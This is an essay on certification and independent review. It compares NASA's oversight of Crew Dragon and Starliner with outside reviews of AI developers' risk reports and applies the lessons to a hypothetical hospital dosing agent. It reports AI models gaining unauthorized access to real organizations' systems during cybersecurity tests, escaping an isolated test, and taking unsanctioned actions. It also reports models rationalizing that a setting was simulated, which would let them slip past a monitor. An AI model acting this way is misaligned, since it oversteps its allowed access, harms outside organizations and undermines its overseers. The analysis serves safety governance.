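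Crew Dragon shows that a privately owned capsule built at a fixed price can succeed. Its record is much weaker evidence of how safe that arrangement is. Twelve missions without losing a crew rule out only a risk above about 22 percent per mission, at 95 percent confidence. A capsule with a 1-in-20 chance of killing its crew on each flight would still have a 54 percent chance of completing 12 flights without a loss.

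The two companies also differed in their experience, their testing and the attention NASA gave them. SpaceX had been flying cargo Dragons to the station since 2012, and it tested its abort system in flight, which Boeing did not do. Steve Stich, who manages the program, said in 2020 that it is natural to spend more time on a provider with a newer approach, and that NASA may not have spent enough on Boeing's more traditional one.

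Crew Dragon's success and Starliner's failure could mean that a capable vendor can succeed with little supervision, or that Crew Dragon succeeded partly because NASA supervised it more closely than Starliner. Two cases are too few to tell which is right. Records of how many analyses NASA's engineers checked at each company, and how many problems they found, would be better evidence. Full control by the agency is not a safe alternative either, since NASA owned the shuttle's design and lost two crews.

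NASA's aim of having two providers encouraged it to accept Starliner's risks, though it also gave Wilmore and Williams another way home. NASA was right to want a second vehicle, but it was a mistake to let that wish influence the judgment of whether Starliner was fit to fly. A hospital that wanted an AI dosing agent to relieve a shortage of pharmacists could make the same mistake.

### Who has to prove what

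Starliner's crewed flight went ahead before anyone had established why its thrusters kept failing, so in practice the burden was on doubters to show that the capsule was unsafe.

Anthropic formally accepts the burden for its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) is laid out much like a safety case, with numbered claims, including one that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. (A misaligned model acts in ways its developers did not intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called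 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A reviewer can therefore think the risk is probably low and still find the case for safety weak. METR's review was not binding, but a NASA Technical Authority in its position would have had good grounds to withhold agreement until the evidence improved.

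In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, a threshold that a model has plausibly crossed should count as crossed, because otherwise a developer could avoid the consequences of a threshold by measuring badly.

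The hospital should write the default into the dosing agent's certificate. Suppose the agent once orders ten times the right dose of heparin, the gate blocks the order, and engineers cannot reproduce the error. Under the rule proposed here, the agent would go back to the stage in which a pharmacist approves every dose, even if the executive argued that one unexplained event in thousands of stays proves nothing. It would stay there until the developer found the cause or showed that the gate stops every error of that kind.

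### Access that reviewers use

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even with this limited access, they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

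METR later got much more access, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. The terms let METR state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

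NASA's report on Starliner also has large redactions, partly at Boeing's direction. These redactions matter less because NASA's engineers can read the full version before NASA decides whether to certify the capsule. METR does not decide whether to certify Anthropic's models, and everyone else has to rely on METR's summary.

The unused simulator data suggests testing any access agreement by asking what the reviewers requested, what they read and which results they reproduced. A rule could require the dosing agent's safety authority to repeat 50 of the developer's simulated stays, chosen at random from those in which the agent made a serious error, before the executive could apply for a certificate. An application without the results would be incomplete. The authority would then have to use its access even if it trusted the developer, as NASA trusted Boeing.

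### What a reviewer loses by refusing

NASA would have risked losing its second provider by refusing Starliner. According to Aerospace America, NASA's wish to keep two providers at times overrode concerns about technical problems. An AI reviewer can have softer reasons to go along with a developer, such as social ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them.

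The criticism of METR's authority is correct, and a law could fix the problem. The criticism of its independence is harder to judge. METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic, and METR (2026) had already found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a critical review harms the company far less than a refusal would, and nobody knows how METR would act if its answer could delay a profitable model by three months.

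Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the risk assessment, and its report includes that review. The review may catch errors of reasoning, but a certifier should give it little weight as an independent check because Claude could share the weaknesses being assessed.

Starliner also shows that separate funding is not enough. NASA's Technical Authorities did not depend on the program for money, yet people outside the program still felt shut out of the debate. The dosing agent's three authorities should therefore receive test data at the same time as the hospital executive and have the right to attend any meeting about the data. The hospital should avoid announcing savings from the agent before certification, because managers who have already promised those savings will find a refusal harder to accept.

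### Classifying an incident promptly

A mishap classification affects who investigates and who decides. NASA argued over the Starliner crew's return without declaring a mishap or a high-visibility close call. In December 2025 Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that such a declaration soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority over the return.

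AI developers faced a similar decision in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on July 23 and found the incidents the next day. It contacted the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

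That was quick, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

| Event | Happened | Noticed | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starliner's thruster failures | June 6, 2024 | The same day | February 19, 2026, as a Type A mishap |
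| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | September 9, 2026, as misalignment |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | Preliminary assessment on September 9, 2026 |

NASA noticed its problem at once but took far too long to classify it. Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents but classified them faster. A crew cannot overlook a capsule that stops moving forward, but an AI agent's harmful actions may be recorded in a log among thousands of ordinary ones. Developers could meet a reporting deadline by not looking for incidents, so the deadline should come with a duty to search for them.

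Anthropic also changed its classification of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described a security failure and two alignment problems. By September 9 Anthropic had concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursuing their tasks recklessly. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

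Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But its first classification was the more favorable one to its product, and any vendor that classifies its own incidents has a reason to choose the favorable one. NASA's mishap classes reduce this problem because they depend on consequences, such as damage or loss of control, and not on causes. Anthropic could likewise have rated the severity of its incidents by their consequences on July 24, before anyone knew why the models had acted as they did.

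Anthropic had seen milder forms of both behaviors in earlier models, much as NASA had seen thruster failures on earlier flights. Its testing before release still did not reveal misalignment this severe, and it has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic says that safeguards on its released products would have blocked the three main incidents. That defense is reasonable for ordinary use if the safeguards work independently of the model, but one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's own reasoning that the setting was simulated.

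An outside tester can also make an incident public without waiting for the vendor. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does by default. Testers can cause incidents too, so they should follow the same reporting rules as vendors.

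For the dosing agent, the safety authority should classify every event within 24 hours of discovering it, based on what happened or could easily have happened. A potentially lethal dose that got past the gate would go in the highest class even if a nurse caught it in time. An event in that class would freeze the agent at its current stage and start an independent investigation. The authority could lower the class later if it published its reasons, but it should not wait to classify an event because the cause is uncertain.

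The authority would also have to look for events that nobody reported. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous but unnoticed error in one of every 1,000 stays. If reviewers read the full records of 1,000 randomly chosen stays a month and recognize the error when they see it, they have a 63 percent chance of finding a case in the first month and a 95 percent chance within three months.
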